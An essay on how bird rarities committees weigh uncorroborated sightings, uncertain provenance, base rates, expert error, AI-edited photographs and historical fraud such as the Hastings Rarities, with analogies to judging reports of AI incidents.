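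Bell has a point. A high proportion of uncorroborated records may mean that an observer invents birds or makes many mistakes, but it may also mean that they live far from anyone who could check. If the observer is reliable, other people should usually confirm the birds that stay long enough for someone to visit. A committee could compare the observer's confirmation rate for those birds with that of others in equally remote places, which would be much fairer than counting solitary sightings.

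People usually talk to a chatbot alone, so a panel judging AI incidents that treated lone witnesses as suspicious would begin by doubting most of its reports.

### Birds that may not have come on their own

Committees reject some records even though everyone agrees on the species. BOURC kept the two Asian birds mentioned earlier off the British list for different reasons.

BOURC doubted that any wild Paddyfield Pipit would reach Britain, but with the Mugimaki Flycatcher it doubted only that the individual bird was wild. Evidence that Paddyfield Pipits migrate could change the pipit decision. A series of wild Mugimaki Flycatchers in Europe could strengthen the case for accepting the flycatcher, but it would not establish where the original bird came from.

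People can also move wild birds by ship. In November 2024, a Red-tailed Tropicbird turned up on a container ship in the port of Los Angeles. Five CBRC members voted against the record because nobody could know when or where the bird had boarded on the voyage from China. In the same year, the committee rejected a record of a Yellow-headed Caracara, a South American bird of prey, found scavenging at a butcher's shop near Los Angeles. The species has been spreading north, but the doubters said a ship might have helped it and noted the lack of records from northern Mexico and the south-western United States.

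### Veit's objection

In *The Provenance of Vagrants and Their Evaluation by Rarities Committees* (2004), Richard Veit argued that committees were misjudging birds that might have escaped from captivity. Veit, a biologist who had served six years on the Massachusetts committee, described an increasingly common view that if a bird could have escaped, the chance that it was wild is irrelevant. He thought this was unscientific. Since nobody can prove that a bird is wild, he argued, a committee should weigh the evidence for each explanation and choose the more likely one.

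Veit described accepting an escaped bird as a Type I statistical error and rejecting a wild one as a Type II error. Scientists usually worry more about Type I errors, Veit explained, because they design experiments to detect differences. Committees don't run such experiments, so Veit thought they should worry equally about both errors.

Veit's examples were a Pink-footed Goose, a Garganey and a Cinnamon Teal, which the Massachusetts committee was considering at the same time. There was considerable evidence that these species were expanding their ranges and wandering to the eastern United States more often, and no direct evidence that any of the three birds had escaped. Veit wrote that the mere fact that zoos and wildfowl enthusiasts keep a species is not evidence that a particular bird came from one of them.

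That last step goes a little too far. If three wild birds of a species reach an area for every escaped one, a newly found bird has a 75% chance of being wild before anyone examines it. If nobody kept the species, the chance would be close to 100%. So captivity matters, but the rate of escapes relative to wild arrivals matters more. According to the British Ornithologists' Union, dealers trade even in unlikely birds such as swifts, so a committee that rejected every bird with any chance of captive origin would have to reject many ordinary vagrants.

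The choice of threshold can be made explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the bird is wild, *E* the cost of accepting an escape, and *W* the cost of rejecting a wild bird. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E*, and rejecting has an expected cost of *pW*. Accepting is better when:

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *W*)

If accepting an escaped bird and rejecting a wild one are treated as equally bad, as Veit recommends, the threshold for accepting a record is a 50% chance that the bird is wild. If accepting an escape is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%. The view Veit attacked would put it at 100%, which makes sense only if rejecting a wild bird does no harm.

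Different thresholds for different decisions seem reasonable. A mistaken first record adds a species to a national list, while one escaped duck among dozens of accepted records changes little. Veit is right that a committee needs a reason for treating the errors unequally, but a first record's effect on the list may be such a reason.

### How committees handle uncertain origin

British practice now answers much of Veit's complaint. BOURC has published criteria for telling wild ducks and geese from escapes, including migration patterns and the other species a wild bird might travel with. It turned down the Bearded Vulture, but admitted the Dalmatian Pelican, Western Swamphen and Chinese Pond Heron after detailed reviews of difficult cases. It could hardly have admitted all three if it rejected every bird that might have escaped.

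The BBRC's rules for the Ferruginous Duck are more specific. Wild birds visit Britain every year, but collectors also keep the species, and a project in Germany released 798 of the ducks between 2012 and 2019. The committee accepts a duck if it is fully winged and has no ring, arrives and leaves at suitable times of year, and is not a suspected local escape. An unringed escape that appeared in the right month could pass, so the BBRC evidently tolerates some risk of accepting escaped birds as wild. Unringed offspring of the released ducks count as wild.

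The BBRC's majority rule on provenance is close to the 50% threshold Veit wanted, though a majority of voters is not a probability. California's rule is stricter. But weighing probabilities would probably not have got the record of the tropicbird on the ship accepted, because the voyage from China is more than 5,000 nautical miles long and only the last few hundred are within the CBRC's area.

In the BBRC's report for 2023, the appendix for birds of uncertain origin has 25 entries, 21 of them ducks and geese. It keeps the evidence available without counting the birds as wild. The Ross's Goose joined the British list after one of BOURC's five-yearly reviews of Category D. This did not settle the origin of each bird, so the BBRC then published 18 accepted individuals but put other Ross's Geese in the appendix, including birds from 2017 and 2018 that had previously been in Category D.

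The California Bird Records Committee has no fixed timetable for such reviews, but it allows a later pattern of natural occurrence to count as new evidence. Benson and colleagues say the caracara could benefit from this if more appear between its normal range and California.

These arrangements only partly solve the problem. A report listed in an appendix is still left out of the main totals, so a researcher who uses only those totals will treat "uncertain" as "no". A probability beside each entry would be more informative, if committee members could estimate one reliably.

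### What rejection does to the observer

Committees struggle to convince people that a rejection is only about the evidence. NIRBC, Northern Ireland's committee, says non-acceptance "does not usually mean" that it thinks the observer was mistaken, though members sometimes do think so. In British Birds' *Records not accepted*, the BBRC complained that observers still widely misunderstood the term. The BBRC's current heading, "Not Proven", puts a little more emphasis on the evidence, but observers who are certain of what they saw may find it just as insulting.

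California's committee withholds observers' names only when it rejects the identification. Benson and colleagues print the initials of the people who documented the caracara and the tropicbird, because nobody disputes what those birds were. Withholding the other names is considerate, but the place and date still appear, and local birders probably know who reported a Snowy Owl from a plane at Oakland.

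The BBRC's appendix also omits the observers' names, but critics have complained more about the missing reasons. By 1973 Wallace was answering criticism that the committee explained too little. In 1996 Vittery and others argued that it should tell observers why it had rejected their records, and Dominic Mitchell, the editor of *Birdwatch* magazine, made the same case in several editorials. The BBRC has published accounts of selected cases, and two of its members once explained how they would vote on a series of invented reports. These help people understand the general method, but an observer whose record was rejected still needs to know what was missing from it.

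The reason for a rejection can be short. California's committee published a one-sentence explanation for rejecting the Upland Sandpiper report, naming the birds that the description failed to exclude. New Zealand's committee typically sends a response letter three to five months after it receives a report, and Birds New Zealand also runs a searchable online database of submissions and decisions.

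Rejecting records without explanation may damage the data as well as hurt observers' feelings, because people who are repeatedly rejected this way may stop submitting. If those who stop are mostly people whose records the committee tends to doubt, its acceptance rate will rise even though its judgement has not improved, and any genuine rarities they find will be missing from the figures.

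## Experiments and surveys: how reliable are observers, pictures and reviewers?

In an experiment, researchers can count observers' mistakes because they know the right answer beforehand. They can't work out how often observers are wrong from committees' published decisions, because nobody knows for certain which birds were there. Even when observers are nearly always right, most of their reports of a very rare species can still be false.

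### Why rare species attract false reports

Suppose a rare bird has a common look-alike that observers see 10,000 times as often, and they mistake the common bird for the rare one once in 1,000 sightings. Suppose also that they always recognise the rare bird when they see it. There will then be ten false reports of the rare bird for every correct one, so only about 9% of those reports will be correct, even though observers identify the common bird correctly 99.9% of the time.

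These figures are illustrative, but the relation behind them is general:

false reports per true report = (sightings of the look-alike per sighting of the rarity) × (error rate)

The next table keeps the error rate at one in 1,000 and changes only how much more common the look-alike is than the rare species. The last column uses Bayes' rule, as before. It shows how many times more likely the evidence must be after a real sighting than after a mistake to give the report a 95% chance of being right.

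| Look-alikes per rare bird | False reports per true report | Chance that a report is right | Strength needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 91% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50% | 19 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9% | 190 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1% | 1,900 |

A brief description might be enough in the first row but would fall far short in the last, even if the same careful person wrote both. Reports of rare AI failures probably have the same problem, because ordinary conversations that users misread or quote out of context may vastly outnumber real failures.

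The table assumes that all observers make mistakes at the same rate. In practice their error rates differ, and the most skilled observers are not always the least likely to report a rarity that isn't there.

### Experts and false rarities

*Observer Effects and Avian-Call-Count Survey Quality* (Farmer, Leonard and Horn, 2012) describes an online imitation of a point count, a survey in which an observer records birds from one place. Volunteers listened for pairs of similar-sounding species, one rare and one common. Experts missed 11% of the common species, while moderately skilled volunteers missed 54% of the rare ones. False detections made up 6% of experts' reports of common species and 22% of moderately skilled volunteers' reports of rare ones.

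Skill helped, but it also changed the kind of mistake people made. Moderately skilled volunteers were more likely to report a common species falsely than a rare one, while experts were more likely to report a rare one falsely.

An obvious explanation is that experts want to find rarities. Farmer and colleagues tested this by rewarding some correct detections of rare species, but this made no significant difference. The result doesn't rule out the explanation, because a reward in an online test may motivate people much less than the chance of finding a rare bird in the field.

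The volunteers also said whether they believed their data were free of errors. On average, that belief was wrong 73% of the time. Experts were more confident than the others, but their confidence was no better justified. A committee should therefore give very little weight to an observer's claim to be certain.

A much larger picture quiz gave a similar result. In *Seeing rare birds where there are none*, Bouillard, White and colleagues showed 2,697 people four pictures of each of six common British birds, such as the robin and the starling. Participants typed in their own answers and rated their expertise from 1 to 5. Overall, they identified 78% of the pictures correctly. Self-rated novices identified 35% and self-rated experts 95%.

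The quiz was called "Common British birds", and its introduction explained that the birds were common, but 113 people (4.2%) named at least one species that is rare in Britain or has never occurred there in the wild. These people rated their own expertise higher than the other participants did, and were more likely to have consulted a field guide or website. Some answered "Scottish Crossbill", a species that nobody can identify by sight alone.

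Part of this is unavoidable because, as Bouillard and colleagues acknowledge, a novice who has never heard of a Red-flanked Bluetail can't wrongly report one. The quiz also contained no rare birds, so every rare name was wrong, and experts had no chance to get credit for identifying rarities that novices would miss. Some experts may have suspected a trick question. The result shows that an excellent record with common birds is a poor guarantee of a claim about a rare one, but it doesn't show that experts' reports of rare birds are worse than novices'.

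### The power of suggestion

In August 1982 David Sibley, who later wrote a well-known field guide, was at Cape May in New Jersey, hoping to find rarities such as a Loggerhead Shrike, a small predatory songbird with a dark mask. In Sibley Guides' *Certainty in sight records*, Sibley recalls seeing one on top of a thin post, then moving closer to sketch it and realizing that the shrike and the post were actually a Great Egret, a tall white heron. Shadows on the egret's plumage had created the appearance of a shrike's mask, long tail and posture.

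Sibley thinks that a view of only those first few seconds might have led to a sincere report of a shrike with several diagnostic features. An honest, detailed description can therefore be entirely wrong, and a committee that has only the description may find no fault with it.

Suggestion also makes it harder to combine sightings as evidence. The Ivory-billed Woodpecker of North America may be extinct, but people who believe it survives have asked how likely it is that so many observers were all mistaken. Sibley replied that the mistakes are not independent. A person who glimpses black and white wings may hear an ambiguous knock a moment later and take it for a second woodpecker. The knock then makes the memory of the wings seem clearer, which makes the knock more convincing.

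Suppose a glimpse and a knock are each three times as likely if the woodpecker is present than if it is absent. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds that it is present by nine. If the observer noticed the knock only because of the glimpse, together they may multiply the odds by little more than three. The same applies when several people report the same AI failure after reading about the first case.

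One of Sibley's readers objected that a brief glimpse is a bad model for a sighting in which a person watched two birds at close range for ten minutes and noted many features. That is a fair point against explaining every report by suggestion. Sibley replied that a sight record can't be verified, however good the view was. Another reader said that expectation also helps people find real birds, and described finding an out-of-season Red-throated Loon after deciding to check a bay for loons. Sibley agreed. Observers told to expect nothing would probably miss some real birds.

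### Should a sighting count without physical evidence?

Some biologists would refuse to rely on sightings of rare species unless others can examine physical evidence, such as a specimen or a photograph. McKelvey, Aubry and Schwartz (2008), in *Using anecdotal occurrence data for rare or elusive species*, describe three cases in which people treated unverifiable observations as established facts and conservation suffered. The animals were the Ivory-billed Woodpecker, the wolverine in California and the fisher, a relative of the marten, in the Pacific states. According to the US Forest Service's *Reliance on unverifiable observations hinders successful conservation of rare, elusive wildlife species* (2008), the sightings led to vast overestimates of these animals' range and numbers.

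A species distribution model predicts where an animal lives from the habitat at places where people have recorded it. Aubry, Raley and McKelvey (2017), in *The importance of data quality for generating reliable distribution models*, found that a model built from unscreened reports of fishers probably described a mixture of fisher and marten habitat. Martens are still fairly common high in the Cascade Range and the Sierra Nevada, so even if observers only occasionally mistook them for fishers, many of the fisher records could be martens. More reports would not help if they contained the same mistake.

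McKelvey and colleagues propose standards of proof that become stricter as a species becomes rarer. Sightings might be enough for a common species, while one thought extinct would need indisputable physical evidence. They also accept that unproven sightings can give early warning of a decline.

Requiring physical evidence also excludes true records, and whether that loss is worthwhile depends again on the base rate. Suppose physical evidence accompanies 30% of genuine reports and one in 1,000 mistaken ones. If a species attracts 100 genuine reports and 1,000 mistaken ones, the requirement leaves about 30 genuine reports and one mistake. That is a great improvement for anyone drawing a map, even though it rejects about 70 genuine reports. If the species attracts 100 genuine reports and only ten mistaken ones, the same requirement rejects about 70 genuine reports to remove about ten mistaken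 ones, which is much harder to defend.

The losses are also uneven. A bird that calls at night or flies past a headland is less likely to be photographed clearly than one that stays in a garden for a week. Under a rule requiring a photograph or recording, California's committee could not have accepted the Golden-winged Warbler that one person described without either. An equivalent rule for AI incidents would favour people who keep full logs, which most members of the public don't do.

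Later evidence doesn't necessarily confirm earlier reports. In February 2008, remote cameras photographed a wolverine in the central Sierra Nevada, where biologists believed the species had been extinct since 1922. The pictures showed that one wolverine was there in 2008, but not that earlier reports were correct. Sibley similarly argues that a photograph of the woodpecker taken tomorrow would make the old sightings more credible without proving any of them.

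A register can apply McKelvey's standard to its conclusions and still keep unproven reports as warnings, much as the BBRC keeps birds of uncertain origin in an appendix.

### What experts see in a picture

A photograph lets people who weren't there examine the bird, and a later committee can look at it again, but somebody still has to identify what the picture shows. The nature-recording platform iNaturalist requires a photograph or sound recording before an observation can reach "Research Grade".

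In *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (2016), Austen, Bindemann and colleagues showed seven experts and 40 non-experts 20 pairs of field-guide illustrations of bumblebees. Half the pairs showed two bees of the same species, and the rest showed two different species. Participants answered "same", "different" or "don't know", and went through the set three times.

The experts could name about 21 species each, while the non-experts averaged less than one. Yet the experts were right on only 56% of trials, and all the groups scored between 54% and 57%. Guessing would have given 50%. The experts answered "don't know" 11% of the time, compared with under 5% for the others, and were right about 63% of the time when they gave an answer. Everyone did worse when the species differed, with only 43–49% correct, and often mistook two species for one.

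Repeating the test did not remove the errors. In 27% of cases, participants gave the same wrong answer all three times. Experts were more consistent than non-experts overall, but not significantly more consistent in their correct answers. This is a problem for a committee that relies on recirculation, because a member who has misread a picture may misread it again.

The 56% figure is not a reliable estimate for bird committees, because the test had only seven experts, used paintings by different artists, and gave participants no information on place, date or behaviour. Committee members usually have all three, and birds are probably easier to identify than bumblebees. In other tests that Austen and colleagues cite, experts did better but still made mistakes. Experts classifying dinoflagellates, a group of microscopic plankton, were 72% accurate, ranging from 38% to 95% depending on the species.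 Experts judging whether two photographs showed the same individual mountain bongo, a kind of antelope, did better than non-experts but still made mistakes on at least one trial in five.

Researchers seldom check the experts in this way. *Quantifying effectiveness and best practices for bumblebee identification from photographs* notes that most studies of bumblebee identification compare volunteers' answers with an expert's and assume the expert is right.

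### Pictures that AI has altered

An honest observer used to be very unlikely to supply a false photograph by accident, which gave photographs a great advantage over descriptions. AI editing has weakened that advantage.

Menzie (2024), in *AI-generated images and their impact on birding*, tested Adobe Photoshop's AI tools on real photographs. In one test, Menzie used the software to remove a rock that hid the lower half of a Black Redstart. The removal was convincing, but the plumage generated in its place lacked the species' red colour under the tail. The software also added a chick, unprompted. In another test, Menzie cropped off the wing-tip of a European Honey-buzzard and used the software to restore it. One of the three results had an additional long feather, which made the wing resemble that of a different species, the Crested Honey-buzzard.

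At that time the software still failed when Menzie asked for a specific rare sandpiper at a specific English nature reserve. Fakes have since improved. A team led by Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, asked Google's Gemini for a Red-winged Blackbird on a branch, and Particle's *The creatures born from code* describes the result as fairly convincing apart from an odd number of tail feathers. *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson 2026) documents a second AI-generated praying mantis submitted to iNaturalist, which was much more plausible than the first, whose anatomy was impossible.

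In 2026 Lees and others published a warning that such pictures could contaminate the databases scientists use to map species. They reported that people had already found hundreds of fake images, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*. Lees said outright hoaxes were rare. In one case, a photographer in central Brazil took a picture of an Epaulet Oriole, a common local bird, and asked an AI tool to make it "look better". The tool added parts of a Red-winged Blackbird, a North American species, and the result became a false record far outside that bird's range.

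The photographer had seen a real bird and apparently meant no harm. The unedited file would have exposed the mistake, while questions about honesty or birding experience would not, which is a strong reason for committees to require original files. Menzie also suggests that photographers declare their edits, which would help when honest people don't realise that editing out a leaf can alter a feather in the image.

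Nobody knows how common such images are. Users had flagged only 1,400 of more than 610 million images on iNaturalist for AI use, or about one in 436,000. Hawking (2026) reports in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* that Lees and colleagues concede that many more may go undetected. The rate may also be higher among the pictures that reach a rarities committee, because most images on iNaturalist presumably show ordinary species, while committees receive the kind of picture that an AI tool has turned into something extraordinary.

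A few fakes can make photographs much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, with ten false reports for every true one, suppose half of the true reports come with a convincing photograph. If one false report in 1,000 does too, a photograph has a strength of 500 and makes a report about 98% likely to be right. If AI editing raises that share to one in 50, the strength falls to 25 and the probability to about 71%. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a committee can't treat all photographs as equally strong evidence. Forged screenshots of AI output create the same problem.

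The OECD incident monitor's entry on the altered pictures, *AI-Enhanced Bird Photos Undermine Scientific Research*, classes them as an AI incident because false sightings had already occurred. Its automated summary lists the affected group as "workers", a label that fits birdwatchers and most people who use their data poorly.

### Identification apps and the people who check them

Most bird sightings never reach a rarities committee. Many go to eBird, a database run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that holds more than two billion observations. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* explains that a filter flags any species or count unusual for the place and date. The observer must add a comment, and a volunteer reviewer decides whether to confirm the report. Most other sightings need no physical evidence. Reviewers may ask less of people they know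 to be reliable, which the Center admits can cause arguments.

Merlin, an identification app from the same laboratory, has given these volunteers more work. Since 2021 its Sound ID feature has used AI to identify birds by their sounds. Tim Carney, who reviews reports in Maryland, used to write to observers about up to 50 uncommon species in a typical migration season. He said in Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* that this workload had grown dramatically as people submitted Merlin's identifications without enough evidence. The published examples include a European plover in Arkansas and a South American jay in a Michigan garden.

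Those mistakes are easy to catch. Errors involving the Philadelphia Vireo are harder to catch, because its song is extremely similar to that of the more common Red-eyed Vireo. Telling the two apart depends on the rhythm of a longer stretch of song than the three seconds Merlin analyses at a time. Merlin can also mistake a mockingbird for the species it is imitating. If a hundred people report a Philadelphia Vireo because the app named one, their reports represent far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

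Merlin's project manager, Drew Weber, replies that birders have probably overlooked many Philadelphia Vireos and that the app may be correcting this. Merlin may also be picking up high-pitched songs that birders with hearing loss miss. So a sudden rise in reports could mean more errors, better detection or both, and Audubon says the effect on eBird's data is not yet clear. A reviewer can often decide an individual case if the observer uploads the recording, but has nothing to check if the observer writes only "Identified by Merlin".

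In 2017 Streby and three anonymous colleagues tested eBird's review process by creating 196 fictitious birdwatchers and submitting 19,491 fictitious observations (*Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*). eBird accepted all 19,296 observations that fitted its expectations for the place and date. The other 195 were slightly outside the expected range or season, and about a third of those received no apparent scrutiny in the following months.

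Streby and colleagues conclude that eBird mainly confirms existing expectations, and that it accepts at most 29% of "true observations" that don't fit them. The first conclusion is well supported, although it partly follows from the design, since the filter accepts expected species automatically. The second doesn't follow from the test, because the 195 unexpected birds were as fictitious as the rest, so any reviewer who rejected one was right. The experiment could measure how many false reports eBird accepted, but not how many true ones it rejected.

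The concern about circularity is still reasonable, because reviewers set the filters from past data and the filters influence which new data enter the database. The first records of a species that is moving north will look like mistakes. Reviewers can partly avoid this by updating the filters as good evidence arrives.

The study's ethics are also in dispute. The paper argues that an audit needs deception, because an organisation that knows about the test may behave differently. The University of Toledo's ethics board barred the researchers from using 0.5% of the data, so they could not report whether acceptance varied with the invented observers' region, sex or race. A committee could avoid much of this dispute if its members agreed in advance that some of their files would be tests.

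### Would two committees reach the same decision?

Nobody appears to have published a test in which two rarities committees judge the same file without knowing each other's decision. Records reviewed by two bodies don't provide such a test, because BOURC already knows the BBRC's decision, and eBird's reviewers in Vermont follow the state committee's rulings.

Under the voting model used earlier, disagreement could be common in difficult cases. If seven in ten experts would accept a file, it would pass California's four rounds about half the time, assuming members voted afresh in each round. Two such committees would therefore disagree on it about half the time, even with equally skilled members and the same evidence.

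A test would need to allow for agreement by chance. If two committees each accept 86% of records, they will agree on about 76% even if their decisions are unrelated, because both accept nearly everything. Statisticians often correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance predicts, and 1 when they always agree. If the two committees agreed on 90% of records, kappa would be only about 0.58.

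Drug-safety researchers have run this kind of test on the similar problem of deciding whether a medicine caused one patient's bad reaction. Doctors often can't safely give the drug again to find out. Naranjo, Busto, Sellers and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, asked two physicians and four pharmacists to assess 63 suspected reactions independently. Using the usual categories of definite, probable, possible and doubtful, pairs of assessors agreed on 38–63% of cases, and kappa was between 0.21 and 0.40.

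The same six assessors later reassessed the cases using a scored questionnaire, with questions such as whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug and whether it improved when the patient stopped. Agreement rose to 83–92%, and kappa to 0.69–0.86. California's committee leaves the criteria to each member, but a panel on AI incidents could probably increase agreement in a similar way by giving its members specific questions. Higher agreement doesn't prove that the answers were more accurate, though. If the questionnaire gives too much weight to timing, for instance, all six assessors may blame the drug for an illness that merely began on the same day.

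## Case histories: bird records disputed for years or reversed

The Hastings Rarities are the most drastic British case of ornithologists changing their minds about bird records decades later. In 1962, in *British Birds*, Max Nicholson and James Ferguson-Lees proposed deleting 595 records made between 1892 and 1930, 542 of dead birds and 53 of live ones. They did not claim to know which records were false.

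The birds came from a small area around Hastings, and many passed through the shop of George Bristow, a taxidermist in St Leonards-on-Sea. Collectors paid more for rare birds killed in Britain, so a dealer could profit by importing dead ones and claiming they were killed locally. Nicholson and Ferguson-Lees suspected somebody had done this for years, perhaps shipping the birds on ice.

### How the Hastings statistics worked

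The statistical case came from a companion paper, John Nelder's *A statistical examination of the Hastings Rarities*. Nelder, a statistician, examined whether the mix of records around Hastings resembled the mix elsewhere. He did not try to calculate how many rare birds the area should have produced, because almost all the information about how many people were looking, and how hard, had been lost.

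Nelder counted every rarity published for Kent and Sussex from 1895 to 1954 if the source named the observer or identifier, dated the bird to within a year and expressed no doubt. Birds of one species found within five miles and seven days of each other counted as a single occurrence. This left 1,015 occurrences, which Nelder grouped by area (within about 20 miles of Hastings Pier, the rest of Sussex, the rest of Kent) and by period (1895–1924 and 1925–1954).

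The species then went into three classes, based on how many English records a standard handbook gave for each. Species in the rarest class had fewer than 20 records, and those in the middle class had 20 to 99. The handbook did not count records for species in the least rare class.

| Area and period | Rarest | Middle | Least rare | Share in rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings, 1895–1924 | 243 | 108 | 165 | 47% |
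| Hastings, 1925–1954 | 54 | 51 | 103 | 26% |
| Rest of Sussex, 1895–1924 | 15 | 16 | 45 | 20% |
| Rest of Sussex, 1925–1954 | 19 | 13 | 32 | 30% |
| Rest of Kent, 1895–1924 | 11 | 11 | 22 | 25% |
| Rest of Kent, 1925–1954 | 26 | 28 | 53 | 24% |

To test whether the first row differs from the others by more than chance, Nelder used the chi-squared statistic:

χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

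If all the groups shared the same mix of classes, early Hastings would be expected to have about 187 occurrences in the rarest class. It had 243, and that difference alone adds about 17 to chi-squared. Summed over all three classes, for early Hastings and for the other five groups combined, chi-squared is 57.4. Chance alone would produce a value above 6 only 5% of the time, and one as high as 57.4 about once in three trillion tries. The other five groups barely differed from one another, with a chi-squared of 3.55 when chance would produce about 8 on average.

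Early Hastings also had an unusually high share of occurrences involving more than one bird. In the rarest class, 25% of its occurrences involved two or more birds, compared with 12% elsewhere. It had 24 occurrences of three or more birds in that class, while the other five groups had one between them.

The timing of the Hastings records was also strange. In the rest of Sussex before 1925, the yearly number of rarest-class occurrences closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected when rare events happen independently at a steady average rate. Eighteen years had no occurrences, compared with a predicted 18.2, and ten years had one, compared with a predicted 9.1. Around Hastings, the number rose sharply in the early 1900s and fell sharply after 1916, and its peak years did not match those in adjacent areas.

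The obvious innocent explanation, that Hastings had more or keener observers, fits poorly with the records from the rest of Kent. There, the number of occurrences more than doubled between the two periods while the mix hardly changed, so more observers apparently find more of everything. Nelder reasoned that accepting all the Hastings records would mean believing in observers who reported the rarest birds and left out many of the less rare ones.

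Nelder concluded only that the figures made a "strong prima facie case for a thorough investigation" into how the records came about. He doesn't mention Bristow in the paper or say that any particular bird was a fraud.

### Which of the records were false?

A 2021 reassessment argued that the kind of observers Nelder thought so unlikely may have existed. Hastings had several competitive collectors who wanted to publish records of exciting birds, and editors preferred to print such records. Published records are not a random sample of what people found, and a moderately rare bird may not have seemed worth writing up in a place famous for rarer ones.

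This is a good objection, but selective publication would have to account for a great deal. If all 243 of the rarest-class occurrences were genuine and the three classes occurred in their usual proportions, people around Hastings must have left about 330 occurrences of the least rare class and 120 of the middle class unpublished. Together, that is nearly as many as the 516 they published. The reassessment's main example of selective publication is the Storm Petrel, which isn't among the species Nelder analysed. Selective publication also wouldn't explain why there were 243 rarest-class occurrences, more than four times as many as birdwatchers found in the same area over the next 30 years. Bristow's network of local men with guns, who knew he would buy unfamiliar birds, might account for some of the difference. It might also explain some of the groups, since men who were paid for each bird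 had a reason to shoot any others with it.

Another objection, that the list included genuine records which inflated the case, is right about the number of records condemned but does not explain Nelder's anomaly. Of the 53 sightings, 32 were of birds that someone killed the same day or soon afterwards, so many individual birds were probably counted twice. But genuine records with the ordinary mix would have made early Hastings look more like its neighbours.

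So the set as a whole is still very hard to accept, but the calculation can't identify which records are false. If all 165 of the least rare occurrences were genuine and the true mix was the ordinary one, about 81 of the 243 occurrences in the rarest class should be genuine and about 162 false. A record picked at random from that class would then have about two chances in three of being false. Deleting all 243 would remove the false records along with about 81 true ones.

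Separating locally shot birds from imported ones requires evidence about each bird, and some exists. Local ornithologists examined 283 of the 542 specimens while they were fresh or newly mounted, looking for signs such as fresh blood and sunken eyes. To use an invented figure, if a locally shot bird were four times as likely to pass this check as an imported one, passing would change the odds from two to one against a record to two to one in its favour. Some of the examiners were Bristow's customers, but a record with a credible examination clearly deserves more trust than one without.

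Nicholson and Ferguson-Lees deleted all the Hastings records because they could not tell the genuine ones from the false ones. This is defensible for a national list, since the aim was to keep false records out and any species that really visits Britain should turn up again. After critics objected, Nicholson and his colleagues accepted in *The Hastings Rarities again* (*British Birds*, 1969) that up to about 250 of the records could be genuine.

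A register of AI incidents could use Nelder's method to detect a source whose reports differ sharply from everyone else's. That difference would justify investigating the source, but not telling one of its users that their report was false.

### The case against Bristow

Bristow had been dead for 15 years when the papers appeared. Nicholson and Ferguson-Lees named him repeatedly, and newspapers turned their suspicions into a story about a master hoaxer. His old shop now has a blue plaque commemorating the affair.

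The 2021 reassessment found no solid evidence that Bristow was guilty. It also found that the case for profiteering included no price for any bird he had sold. Some prices survive. Maidstone Museum paid him £18 for 28 birds, and one eager collector paid an average of about £2 11s each for 42 Hastings Rarities. Bristow evidently charged keen customers more, but far less than the £25–30 the press reported for a rare bird.

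The strongest circumstantial evidence is the fall in the number of records after 1916. That year Harry Witherby, the editor of *British Birds*, told Bristow that the journal would publish no more of his rarities unless the ornithologist Norman Ticehurst had seen them fresh. Nicholson and Ferguson-Lees thought that this challenge had frightened a fraudster. Bristow said the records fell because many of his suppliers had gone to war.

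Neither explanation fits all the evidence. If the war caused the decline in records, they should have recovered after 1918. They didn't, but that may be because collecting was going out of fashion and bird protection was getting stricter. Bristow, if he was importing birds, was most successful in 1914 and 1915, when German submarines were sinking ships and the freezers that would have kept small birds fit for stuffing did not yet exist. About 118 of the 595 records date from the war. A fraudster could have bought foreign birds at a London meat market, but its supplies from Europe had almost stopped.

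The fairest verdict on Bristow is probably "not proven", which birdwatchers now use for records. A committee can remove a doubtful record without finding anyone guilty, and Nicholson and Ferguson-Lees would have done much less harm if they had done only that.

The British Ornithologists' Union says its Records Committee (BOURC) judges historical first records by separate criteria, partly because fraud was prevalent at the time. The best-documented offender among collectors of that period is Richard Meinertzhagen, a British soldier who stole museum specimens and gave them false labels. Researchers have been going through his collection bird by bird. They have classed some specimens as almost certainly valid and others as almost certainly fraudulent, while a third group is still in doubt.

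The editors who published the 2021 reassessment suggested tracing the surviving specimens of the Hastings birds and judging each one by normal records-committee standards, but nobody has done this systematically. The British Trust for Ornithology has two boxes of material from the 1962 investigation, including original letters.

### The Druridge Bay curlew

The birds struck out in 1962 included six Slender-billed Curlews, a species that bred in Siberia and wintered around the Mediterranean. Historical Rare Birds' *Slender-billed Curlew* reprints the original accounts. Three were shot on Romney Marsh in 1910, one at Jury's Gap in 1914 and two at Pevensey in 1919. Michael Nicoll, who examined two of the 1910 birds before they were skinned, called the species "easily recognizable" by its short, very slender bill and the pear-shaped black marks on its flanks.

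With those six gone, Britain had no accepted record. From 4 to 7 May 1998, birdwatchers saw, photographed and filmed an odd curlew at Druridge Bay in Northumberland. The British Birds Rarities Committee (BBRC) and BOURC accepted it as Britain's first Slender-billed Curlew. They reversed that decision in December 2013.

This time nobody suspected fraud. According to the British Ornithologists' Union's *Changes to the British List (Dec 13)* (2013), the digital file ran to nearly seven gigabytes, the most material committee members had ever considered for a rarity. In the statement's words, the bird had features that "would previously have been considered diagnostic", but the committees no longer thought them reliable enough to support the only British record of a species that was probably extinct.

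*The review of the record of Slender-billed Curlew at Druridge Bay, Northumberland* (Collinson, Rowlands and colleagues, 2014) explained that the re-examined evidence included the pattern on the underside of the long outer wing feathers, the bird's size and the feathering on its upper legs. The bird in the video was the same, but people now knew more about the common alternative, the Eurasian Curlew.

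Part of the original argument, as marek_walford summarised it on the website BirdForum, was that an abnormal Eurasian Curlew is usually abnormal in one way, such as having pale plumage or a short bill, so a bird that is small, short-billed and pale is very unlikely to be one. If each feature occurs independently in one Eurasian Curlew in 100, only one in a million has all three.

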